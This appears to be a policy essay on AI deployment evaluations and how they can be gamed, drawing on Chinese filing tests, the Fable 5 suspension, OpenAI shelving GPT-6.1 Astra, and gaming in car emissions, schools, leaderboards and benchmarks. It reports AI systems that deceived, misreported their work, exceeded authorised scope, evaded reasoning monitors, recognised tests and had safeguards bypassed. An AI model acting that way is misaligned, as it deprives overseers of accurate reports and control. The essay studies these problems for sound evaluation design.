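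A technical standard from February 2024 specifies the tests. The company compiles at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, which range from subversion and separatism to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it ought to answer. Without the last requirement, a company could pass by making its model refuse nearly everything.

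A company writes its own test questions, so the test would be easy to game if officials didn't also check. The Financial Times' *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024) quotes an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou who said officials came to its office to test the model. The company failed the first time and didn't get a clear reason. It asked other companies for advice, made adjustments and passed the second time, after a process that took months.

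This is one anonymous account, and the regulator publishes lists only of services that have passed, so outsiders can't calculate for China what Sacks and colleagues calculated for drugs. The account does show how vague feedback can affect a company. If the company doesn't know which answers made it fail, it can't simply train on those questions, but it can't make a targeted repair either. It has to guess what to fix, and well-connected companies presumably guess better.

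There is reasonable evidence that Chinese models have changed in everyday use, not only when officials are watching. Wired's *Here's How DeepSeek Censorship Actually Works* (2025) tested R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, both in the company's app and outside it. Some of the censorship came from a filter in the app and disappeared when reporters ran the model elsewhere, but the censorship that came from training remained. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, likewise found that Chinese models refused political questions more often than foreign models did and gave shorter and less accurate answers.

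None of this evidence isolates the effect of the filing test. Chinese companies also face censorship law, continuing supervision and punishment for what their services output after launch, so comparing Chinese and foreign models measures the combined effect of all these pressures. Comparing the version of a model that failed with the version that later passed would be much better evidence.

The change also seems concentrated on what the authorities care about most. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI, reported that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. The US government has an interest in making a Chinese rival look bad, and CAISI wasn't testing the service that DeepSeek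 had filed. But we shouldn't expect a review that checks mainly for forbidden speech to produce systems that resist misuse.

### The suspension and return of Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market three days after its release, although the model had not failed any formal test. Fable 5 is the public version of a model that Anthropic also offers to selected organisations, with fewer safeguards, as Mythos 5. Anthropic released both on 9 June.

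According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. On 12 June the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

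The executive order on AI that President Trump had signed ten days earlier says it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, but export controls had the same practical effect as licensing. Sources told Fox Business that the government had made clear to Anthropic that this release would be the order's first test case (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

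Administration officials said the workaround opened up the full hacking abilities of the more powerful Mythos 5, but Anthropic says it exposed no abilities unique to that model. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its much smaller Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit.

They also disagree about how Anthropic responded. A senior official told Fox Business that the company was reckless and didn't take the request for a fix seriously. A source close to Anthropic said that the first call included no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. If the official is right, the controls were a penalty for a slow response. By the source's account, Anthropic had failed a review without knowing what it had got wrong, much like the company in Hangzhou.

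Anthropic's main fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look dangerous. The company trained it to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, it says, the model may give information that isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. An older model, Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead.

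The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the decision and said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

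### Repair, or a fix for one finding?

The fix clearly addressed the finding. Whether it was a repair depends on how much danger there was originally and how much of that danger the classifier removed.

By Anthropic's account, there was little danger to remove. The company had deliberately set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it says the Amazon technique got some of these through but nothing seriously harmful. If so, the new classifier improved safety only slightly, though it greatly affected whether Anthropic could sell its product. It would be odd to blame the company for this, even though it resembles gaming, because the government had in effect asked for it.

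If the officials were right, the classifier matters much more, and so does its narrowness, because blocking one route to a dangerous ability leaves the ability in place for anyone who finds another. The 99% figure applies to "the specific technique" and doesn't measure how well the classifier blocks techniques that nobody has reported yet. Even with the known technique, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once if each try had an independent 1% chance, though repeated attempts might also attract attention.

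The best evidence of a broader repair would be a test by people looking for new ways to bypass the safeguards. CAISI may have run such a test. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) repeats this verdict but takes it from Anthropic, so it isn't independent confirmation. The praise also seems to cover the old safeguards, which were in place when the government stepped in. Either those were already extraordinarily strong, which makes the suspension hard to explain, or the praise was wrong about them and is weak evidence for the new ones.

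Anthropic concedes that its fix, a new classifier, flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained about the model being too restrictive. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase, and unlike the Chinese standard, the American process set no public limit on how many harmless requests a model may refuse. A developer under pressure to get its product back will naturally accept more false alarms, because the regulator sees the dangerous answers but not the refusals that customers get.

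Anthropic had strong reasons to settle quickly. Bove points out that it was preparing to sell shares to the public and that investors would worry about a government able to switch off its models. The episode took less than three weeks, compared with a median of 435 days for a refused drug. A filter was the fastest acceptable fix. Retraining the model to remove the dangerous ability would presumably have taken far longer and might have made it worse at the defensive security work that customers wanted.

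Some of Anthropic's promises go beyond the one finding. It will give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and it has started a programme for outside researchers to report new bypasses. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is also drafting a way to score a bypass by how much ability it unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, and how easy it is to use and to find. An agreed score would have been useful in June, when the two sides couldn't agree on whether the flaw was minor or serious.

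### OpenAI shelves a model

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of results from its own tests. It announced the decision on 28 September, shortly before a planned October launch (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and in some tests didn't accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

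According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, the cancelled model was an improvement in other respects: it wrote better, handled complex jobs by itself and was less prone to laziness. These strengths may be connected to its faults, since a model that keeps going when a task gets hard is also more likely to keep going when it should stop and ask. Jain said safety and alignment involve a trade-off.

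The predecessor had set a high standard, at least in testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI ran the test because its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face in July. GPT-6 Astra went beyond its target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards. Following it with a model visibly worse at staying within its limits would have been awkward for OpenAI.

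No regulator had ordered OpenAI to wait, so its decision is some evidence that a developer will sometimes follow a release condition it set itself. But waiting was fairly easy at the time. OpenAI could still sell GPT-6 Astra, and it was already under scrutiny over Hugging Face and had just paused training on its most powerful models after another incident. Releasing a model known to exceed its authority would have looked terrible. A start-up with only one product and no scandal might have released such a model.

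GPT-6.1 Astra never came out. Digital Trends reported in September that OpenAI hoped to reuse its base model, the product of the first and largest stage of training, for later versions of GPT-6. On 17 November, 50 days after the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had only recently resumed training its most capable systems, after cutting off their internet access. It isn't clear whether the new model is built on the shelved one. If it is, it looks as if OpenAI repaired a model that had failed and resubmitted it, acting as both applicant and evaluator.

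The published results don't make clear how complete the repair was. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. The new model might still be far more honest than the shelved one, since OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 rather than GPT-6.1. Or OpenAI might have applied a looser standard in November than in September. Outsiders could tell which only if OpenAI published the shelved model's scores on the same tests and the score it required.

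The passing scores have also become harder to trust. thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested than GPT-6 Astra does, and is better in some tests at evading the monitoring of its written reasoning. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test, even if nobody at the company meant to train it that way.

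## Do companies learn to pass the test without becoming safer?

A system's score can rise because the system has become safer or because it has become better at the test. Evaluators usually see only the score, so they need another way to tell which happened. Car regulators, school districts and AI researchers have faced this problem, and a few of them found good ways to measure it.

### Why effort moves towards what the test measures

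In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the employer pays more for the measured tasks, the worker puts more effort into them and less into the others. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on arithmetic scores might, without cheating, teach arithmetic better but spend less time encouraging curiosity. An employer who cares a lot about the unmeasured tasks may do better with a weaker reward for the measured ones.

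Suppose the safety team at Orrin, an AI company, tests its chemistry assistant, watches for customers who misuse it, and protects the model from theft. If Orrin's right to sell the assistant depends only on how it answers 200 questions about toxic agents, the company will presumably move people from the other two jobs to work on those questions. The assistant might really give fewer dangerous answers, but the company as a whole could become more dangerous because fewer people are working to prevent misuse and theft.

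*How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) examines when a scoring rule can get someone to improve rather than game the score. In its main example, a teacher grades a student on a test and homework. The student can study, which raises both scores, or cheat on the test, or copy the homework from the internet.

Suppose an hour of studying adds two points to both the test and homework scores, an hour of cheating adds three points to the test, and an hour of copying adds three to the homework. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade fastest. But if the grade is the average of the two scores, an hour of studying raises it by two points, while an hour of cheating or copying raises it by only one and a half. Studying is then the student's best choice, even though it isn't the fastest way to raise either score. If points rise in proportion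 to hours, this holds for any weight on the test between one third and two thirds.

Adjusting the weights stops working when the shortcuts are too effective. If cheating and copying each add five points an hour, the student can replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same scores and have 12 minutes left over. No choice of weights makes studying worthwhile. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that whenever such a swap leaves effort to spare, no rule that rewards higher scores can induce the effort the evaluator wants, and that otherwise a weighted sum of the scores can. A more complicated formula therefore won't help if all the tests have easy shortcuts.

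Two of their assumptions fit AI badly. The first is that the evaluator knows how each kind of effort affects the scores, which even AI developers often don't know. The second is that a higher score always brings a better outcome for whoever is being evaluated, whereas a deployment gate gives a developer nothing extra for beating the pass mark. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) adapts the model to pass/fail rules, under which people put in enough effort to be reasonably likely to pass. It also allows for people who don't fully understand the rule.

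### Two ways for Orrin to pass

Orrin's assistant gave eleven dangerous answers and is allowed only four, so Orrin has to eliminate seven. Suppose that repairing the system eliminates 0.7 dangerous answers a week, however users phrase their questions. Training the assistant to refuse one style of question eliminates 3.5 a week, but anyone who asks in another way still gets an answer.

If the evaluation uses only one style of question, Orrin can pass after two weeks of drilling or ten weeks of repair. It will probably choose drilling, and the evaluator will then approve a system that is about as dangerous as before. The evaluator could instead use several styles, such as direct questions, pages from a laboratory notebook and homework problems, and allow at most four dangerous answers in 200 for each.

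| Styles of question in the evaluation | Weeks to pass by drilling | Weeks to pass by repair |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 16 | 10 |

With more than five styles, repair is the faster way to pass, because removing the dangerous knowledge helps with every style at once. Mixing repair and drilling doesn't help Orrin. With eight styles, each week of repair saves 1.6 weeks of drilling, so Orrin should spend all its time on repair. With three styles, each week of repair saves only 0.6 weeks of drilling, so it should only drill.

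These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much worse for the evaluator, with drilling taking even less effort relative to repair. Drilling might also get faster with practice. If drilling on the first three styles also taught the assistant to refuse the fourth, as well as styles the evaluator had never thought of, the drilling would have become a kind of repair.

### Cars that do better in the laboratory

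Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and temporarily switched the engine to a low-emission mode. This is easy to classify as gaming, because the software did not reduce emissions on the road. It was harder to discover, because the official test took place in a laboratory, where the cars were clean.

Car makers mostly gamed tests without secret software. In the European fuel test, a professional driver followed a fixed series of speeds with the car on a treadmill. According to media and industry accounts, car makers taped over the seams in the bodywork, took off the side mirrors and over-inflated the tyres. The rules did not expressly forbid submitting a modified car. The makers also funded the test facilities, which gave the testers little reason to object.

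*Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) measured how much carmakers gamed Europe's laboratory test of fuel consumption. Before 2007, no European policy depended directly on the test result. The EU then announced a limit on the average carbon emissions of the cars each maker sold, calculated from that result, and began enforcing it in 2012. Several countries also tied car taxes to the result. No maker met the limit when the EU announced it, and those that left their cars unchanged would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car.

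Reynaert and Sallee used records from a Dutch fuel-card company to find out how much fuel cars used on the road. Drivers who paid with the card entered their odometer reading at the pump, so the records showed both the fuel bought and the distance driven. The records covered more than 250,000 drivers over twelve years.

For cars built before 2007, the gap between fuel consumption in the laboratory and on the road was small and fairly stable. It then grew, averaging more than 50% for 2014 models, so a car with an official figure of 4 litres per 100 kilometres would typically use more than 6. Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the apparent improvement since the policy began was false. Across Europe, the missing reductions were worth $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014, if the harm from carbon is valued at $40 a ton.

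The timing is the best evidence that this was gaming. Makers had used the same laboratory test for consumer labels for roughly a decade before the policy, so an unrealistic test can't by itself explain why the gap suddenly widened. The pattern was similar for all makers. Most of the drivers had company cars and didn't pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than other people. That could make the gap look too large in every year, but it doesn't easily explain why the gap grew.

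However, about a third of the improvement was real. The policy led manufacturers to make more efficient cars as well as to get better at the test.

In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, car buyers gained from gaming, even when the false ratings fooled them. Some buyers chose a car that cost more to run than they expected, but gaming cost makers less than real compliance, which lowered prices. The benefit from lower prices was about ten times as large as the loss from bad choices under a wide range of assumptions. Without a regulation to comply with, gaming would have hurt buyers, because makers could have charged more for cars that only seemed economical. These results come from an estimated model of the car market, not a direct comparison of prices with and without gaming.

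Society as a whole still loses from gaming, unless the policy was too strict. An AI developer's customers may therefore not complain about it. If Orrin drills its assistant for the test and launches two months early, honest chemists get a useful product sooner, while most of the risk falls on people who never bought it.

Competition can make this worse. In the simulations, the policy roughly tripled a single maker's gain from gaming when all the others were honest. A careful AI developer could face similar pressure if its rivals passed quickly by drilling their systems for the test.

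### Teachers who change the answers

American schools offer a similar case, with better evidence on who cheated. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) used all Chicago pupils' answers on a standardised test in grades 3 to 8 between 1993 and 2000 to study how often teachers or administrators altered the answer sheets or otherwise gave pupils the answers.

They began with scores that jumped and then fell back. Pupils who have learned more should keep at least part of the gain the following year, while pupils whose teacher filled in the answers should not. Jacob and Levitt ranked classes by how much their pupils' scores had risen and calculated

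(rank this year)² + (1 − rank next year)²

where a rank of 1 means the largest gain. A class in the 95th percentile one year whose pupils are in the 10th percentile the next gets 1.71 out of a possible 2. If the pupils are in the 60th percentile the next year, which is more like what a very good teacher might achieve, it gets 1.06.

They also looked for odd patterns in the answers, such as pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong. In one suspicious class, many pupils gave identical answers to the same run of questions in the middle of the test.

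Either sign could have an innocent explanation. A class can have a lucky year, and a teacher who spends a month on fractions will have pupils with similar answers about fractions. But in classes that were unlikely to have cheated, the two signs were almost unrelated, so finding many classes with both was good evidence of cheating. Jacob and Levitt estimate that serious cheating occurred in at least 4–5% of classes each year. The true rate was probably higher, since their method misses subtler help such as extra time. The method also missed many moderate cases when they tested it on answer sheets they had altered themselves.

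The most convincing evidence came when the researchers, with the school district's help, retested some of the classes under conditions that kept teachers from interfering. Scores fell sharply in the classes where they suspected cheating, while the other classes kept their gains. A retest like this is valuable because it can reveal cheating even when no one knows how it was done.

Cheating also responded to incentives as the earlier comparison of its drawbacks and rewards would predict. Chicago made the tests matter more from 1996, particularly for low-achieving pupils, and cheating then rose sharply in low-achieving classes but not in the others. It was less common where it was harder, as in mixed-grade classrooms where pupils took two different exams at once.

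Still, most classes showed no sign of this kind of cheating. Jacob and Levitt also cite several studies suggesting that holding schools accountable for test scores raised real achievement. High stakes probably led to both more learning and more cheating. The European policy similarly led to both better engines and taped-over seams.

### Pupils who no longer count

A school can also raise its average without changing anyone's score by moving weak pupils into a group whose scores don't count. Chicago's official results left out the scores of some special education pupils who took the test. Jacob and Levitt cite several studies, including one from 2002 by the economists David Figlio and Lawrence Getzler, that found schools placed more pupils in special education under test-based accountability.

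Placements could also rise because a new test reveals that some pupils really do need help. Figlio and Getzler found that Florida schools became more likely to classify poor and previously low-scoring pupils as disabled after the state introduced its testing system. This fits gaming, because these are the pupils a school would want to exclude. It's weaker evidence than the Chicago retest, though, because low-scoring pupils are also the most likely to have an unnoticed disability.

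### Twenty-seven versions of one model

AI developers compete hard to rank high on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between two answers from unnamed models. Arena lets developers test unreleased models under false names. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for models that handle images. Google tested ten on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025. The researchers found no private tests by academic laboratories.

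A developer could then publish only the score of the variant it released. Since each score depends partly on which users happened to vote, this gives the same kind of advantage as repeated attempts at an evaluation.

To see how much this matters, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model from the AI company Cohere. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They then entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model that had both done well in internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A developer who could pick the higher score would have gained four places by luck alone in the first case, and nine by a mixture of luck and real differences in the second.

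They also simulated testing larger numbers of variants, but their paper reports the results inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, while another gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten.

Arena disputes much of this. It says the simulation depends on an arbitrary assumption about how much variants differ. By Arena's own analysis, 50 private tests add only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, an advantage that then fades as new users vote on the released model. Arena also points out that the uncertainty ranges for the two identical copies overlap, so the difference between them was noise. It says its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it.

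An unsigned technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, also makes the good point that the simulation mixes up two effects. A developer gets a false advantage if it picks a variant that had lucky votes, but if users really prefer the variant, the developer has found its best model, which is what a leaderboard is for. This is the earlier distinction between entering twelve equally dangerous versions of Orrin's assistant and entering twelve that differ.

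But a developer that can enter many variants exploits the same noise that Arena describes. On the usual scale for such ratings, an 11-point lead means winning only about 51.6% of votes against the lower-rated model. Yet in the part of the ranking where Singh and colleagues entered their identical copies, four other models fell within a 17-point range, so 11 points could be worth two or three places. Khosravi and Huo propose a correction for the number of variants, which would account for this luck.

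Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, was disappointed that Arena did not address developers picking their best score in its first public reply. Arena later said that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until that model had received 2,000 new votes. The new votes would remove most of the luck from the score, though readers may well remember the score that was first reported.

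Both sides have a stake in the argument. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, and Arena is defending its own product.

### Practising on the leaderboard's questions

Correcting scores for luck does not correct for a model having learned what the leaderboard's users like. Singh and colleagues tested this by training versions of a model with different amounts of data from the Arena leaderboard while keeping the total amount of training the same. They measured how often each version beat a rival on Arena-Hard, a set of questions drawn from the leaderboard. The win rate rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix, but performance on other tasks improved little.

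Here the researchers could tell gaming from improvement by checking the model on tests it hadn't been trained for. Arena objects that Arena-Hard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the leaderboard itself. That objection is fair. The experiment also doesn't show that any developer trained its models this way, but it does suggest that a developer who did could raise its scores a lot.

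Large developers also have more material to practise on. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the leaderboard. Private variants increase a developer's share. When the researchers went from one variant of their own to three, their share of the leaderboard's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

### Questions the model has already seen

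A model can also learn a test's answers without anyone intending it to. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems, mostly bugs that people had already fixed in public software. A model gets a description of each problem and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. Many developers train their models on the same public software, which includes the original fixes.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of this benchmark. The company used one of its models to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for at least some problems. OpenAI also found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, but it doesn't estimate how much this raised any model's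 score.

Badly designed tests made it more useful for a model to have seen the original fixes in training. Of 138 problems that an OpenAI model often failed to solve, 59.4% had serious flaws. Some hidden tests required a function with a particular name that the description never mentioned. A programmer working only from the description would probably fail those tests, while a model that had memorized the original fix could pass. In one such case, GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had added the feature the tests required.

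OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it found less prior exposure to the problems. Over eight months, the best models' pass rate on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. Some tests reject correct solutions, and others check so little that an incomplete fix can pass. This second audit concerns faulty questions rather than exposure, but it shows how hard it is to replace a leaked test.

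The leaderboard and the coding benchmarks test capability, and no regulator stopped a company from selling a model because of a bad score on them. They are therefore indirect evidence of what developers would do if a safety evaluation decided whether they could release a system. The motive to score well would probably be stronger in that case, since a developer with a low leaderboard rank loses only some customers, while one that fails the evaluation can't sell the system at all. If the evaluator's questions became public, honest developers would face the same risk of accidentally training on them.

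A developer wants a high score on a coding test but a low score on a test of knowledge about toxic agents. If Orrin's assistant was trained on the evaluator's chemistry questions with their answers, it will look more dangerous than it is, which doesn't help Orrin, but if the questions were paired with refusals, it will look safer than it is. An evaluator should therefore check whether the questions appeared in the training data and, if so, how.

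The two kinds of test also overlap. OpenAI says it tracks coding ability as part of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. A coding score that reflects memory rather than skill could lead OpenAI to overestimate or underestimate a danger.

### Systems that recognise a test

So far the gaming has come from people or, by accident, from the training data. But an AI system might also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

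In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluations will stop being informative unless they account for AI systems that behave strategically. They cite cases in which deployed language models correctly recognised that they were being evaluated. An evaluation is useful only if a system's behaviour in the test is evidence of how it will behave after release. This condition fails if a system behaves well when it notices a test but otherwise pursues something else, or if it deliberately does badly to hide what it can do.

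They stress that a system can defeat a test without being conscious or wanting anything, as Volkswagen's software did. In one of their examples, researchers evolving digital organisms tried to prevent fast reproduction by checking for it in certain test episodes. The organisms evolved to reproduce slowly in those episodes and fast the rest of the time, because the researchers had selected only for passing the check. A developer that keeps adjusting a system until it passes an evaluation could likewise accidentally select for one that behaves safely only when tested.

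Kovařík and colleagues use the example of a coding assistant to show how much depends on the assumption. A company thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, meaning it would sometimes plant security flaws in the code it writes. The company runs 1,000 tests and releases the assistant only if it finds no planted flaw. If a misaligned assistant plants a flaw in 1% of tasks whether or not it is in a test, it has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing them all, so after a pass the company can be almost certain the assistant is safe.

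Now suppose that a misaligned assistant recognises some of the tests and behaves well in those. The following table extends the example.

| Share of tests the assistant recognises | Chance that a misaligned assistant passes all 1,000 | Chance that an assistant that passed is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 37% | 27% |
| 99% | 90% | 47% |
| All | 100% | 50% |

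An assistant that recognises half of 1,000 tests is still very likely to get caught, because it behaves in the other 500 as it would in use. If it recognises 90% of them, the company could compensate by running ten times as many tests. If it recognises every test, running more doesn't help, and a pass leaves the company as unsure as it was before.

One proposal is to use game theory, the mathematics of strategic interaction, to check arguments that passing a test shows a system is safe. In the simplest model, an evaluator tests one copy of a system and then decides whether to release another. If the copies can't tell the test from real use, a misaligned system must either risk failing the test by misbehaving or behave well both in the test and after release. The safety argument therefore depends on how well the system can tell the two situations apart, and a developer that wants to rely on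 the test should have to provide evidence about that.

The paper is an argument for a research programme, and its models are deliberately simple. It doesn't show how often real systems would exploit this. But the table suggests that a modest ability to recognise tests matters much less than a nearly perfect one, so evaluators have reason to measure how well a system recognises tests, not just whether it can.

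### When preparing for a test makes a system safer

Preparing for a test can lead to real improvement. Kleinberg and Raghavan criticise earlier computer science research for tending to treat every attempt to raise a score as undesirable, even though a student who studies because of an exam is doing what the teacher hoped for. A test whose result no effort could change would be impossible to game, but it would also give nobody a reason to improve.

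A broad and realistic safety evaluation might have this effect on AI developers. Suppose the evaluator has chemists spend a week asking Orrin's assistant whatever they like. Orrin can't drill the assistant on a known list of questions, so the obvious way to prepare is to hire its own chemists to do the same and then fix what they find. Those fixes would also protect against members of the public who ask similar questions. Making the evaluation more like ordinary use should also make it harder for a system to recognise, which helps with the problem Kovařík and colleagues describe.

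Some evidence from other fields supports this. About a third of the improvement in European cars was real, even though their test was narrow and predictable. With a better test, the share would presumably have been higher. In the earlier simulation of an online shop, the developer fixed the actual problem after a rejection, partly because each new version was tested on new cases.

However, there is little direct evidence that preparing for safety evaluations has made AI systems safer, and the training experiment with Arena data gives reason for caution. Arena's questions come from a large and varied group of real users, so the test is broader and more realistic than most, yet a model trained on them improved mainly on questions of the same kind. Those users reward answers they like, and a model can get better at producing such answers without getting better at much else. Breadth helps only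 if the quickest way to do well across the whole test is to remove the danger. That may be true for toxic agents, because a system that lacks the dangerous knowledge can't reveal it, however the question is asked. It's less clear for honesty, since a system that has learned only to sound honest could also do well on every style of question.

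## Do evaluation rules lead companies to split or relabel their systems?

Developers have more reason to avoid an evaluation when it is harder to game. They can avoid it in at least five ways, each of which also has an ordinary business reason.

| Practice | How Orrin might use it to avoid an evaluation | Why an honest company might do the same |
|---|---|---|
| Staying below a size threshold | Stop training just before the computing limit | Smaller models cost less to train and run |
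| Dividing a product | Sell the model and the chemistry training separately | Many customers don't need the chemistry |
| Avoiding a retest trigger | Make a large change in small steps, or not at all | Small updates are easier to check and undo |
| Shifting duties to another firm | Let a customer add the chemistry and take on the legal duty | The customer knows its own users better |
| Using a system internally | Keep the assistant in-house and sell what it discovers | Staff find faults by using a system |

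When a company splits or relabels a system, outsiders usually can't tell from that decision alone whether it did so to avoid evaluation or for ordinary business reasons. Comparing many companies is more informative, because avoidance can leave a pattern that ordinary business reasons wouldn't.

### Firms that stop at 49 employees

Bunching is an excess of cases just below a threshold. Economists measure it by fitting a smooth curve to the cases well away from the threshold and using the curve to predict how many should fall near it. More cases than predicted just below the threshold and fewer just above it suggest avoidance.

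French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and meet several other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, studied firms' tax records from 1995 to 2007. If firm sizes followed a regular curve, firms with 50 employees would be only about 4% rarer than firms with 49. The actual number drops sharply at 50 and doesn't return to a regular curve until about 59. Firms also stay at 49 for longer. Of the firms with 49 employees, 12% had the same number the next year, compared with 4% at 47 and 2% at 52.

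They estimate that the duties cost firms the same amount as a 2.3% tax on labour would. Because some productive firms also stay too small, they put the total loss at 3.4% of GDP if wages adjust only partly, as they do in France, or 1.3% if wages adjust fully.

But many firms that declare 49 employees have more. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, counted workers from payroll records, which are much harder to falsify than the headcount on a tax return. In those records, the spike at 49 disappeared. The share of firms declaring fewer workers than were on their payroll rose from about 50% to 70% at the threshold. Firms with 50 workers were especially likely to leave out one, firms with 51 to leave out two, and so on, which careless counting wouldn't explain.

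Leaving workers out of the declared headcount seems to have helped firms avoid the duties. The share of firms that have a works council, or are trying to elect one, jumps from about 25% to 60% when the declared headcount passes 49. Unions often have no other public source for a firm's headcount, and firms face no tax penalty for putting a wrong one on a tax return.

Garicano and colleagues had doubted that misreporting could explain much, because annual hours per worker rise from about 1,650 to 1,710 just below the threshold, as they would if firms were working their staff harder to avoid hiring. Some firms probably did avoid hiring, but the payroll records suggest that most of the spike is misreporting. A longer paper, *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds* (Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu, 2022), finds that the threshold may have little effect on firms' growth.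 If so, the rule costs the economy less than the first study estimated, but it also protects fewer workers than the law intended.

A firm could also split into subsidiaries with fewer than 50 workers each, but it would have to file separate accounts and show that the parts operate independently. The drop at 50 also appears among firms that belong to no group, so splitting can't be the main explanation. The drop is smaller when the researchers count whole groups instead of subsidiaries, which suggests that some groups did split. Dividing software is much cheaper than dividing a factory, so AI developers might split more often.

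The misreporting suggests that developers might also misreport their training computation if an AI rule relied on their own figures. A regulator would want an equivalent of the payroll records to check those figures against, such as data-centre logs or cloud providers' bills.

### Plants that put off upgrades

The US Clean Air Act requires new power plants and factories to install expensive pollution controls, but older ones can run without them until their owners make a "major modification". This part of the law, called New Source Review, works like a rule that an AI system must be retested after a major change. A change that adds 40 tons of sulphur dioxide a year can trigger the requirement, but routine maintenance doesn't count.

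List, Millimet and McHone (2004), in *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act*, found that the rule discouraged factory owners in New York State from modifying existing plants between 1980 and 1990, and did little to speed up the closure of dirty ones. Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of Vintage Differentiated Regulations*, found that when the government began enforcing the rule more strictly in the late 1990s, owners of coal-fired power plants that risked losing their exemption cut capital spending. Bushnell and Wolfram found no clear effect on emissions or on other inputs such as fuel, so the delayed upgrades may have done little environmental harm.

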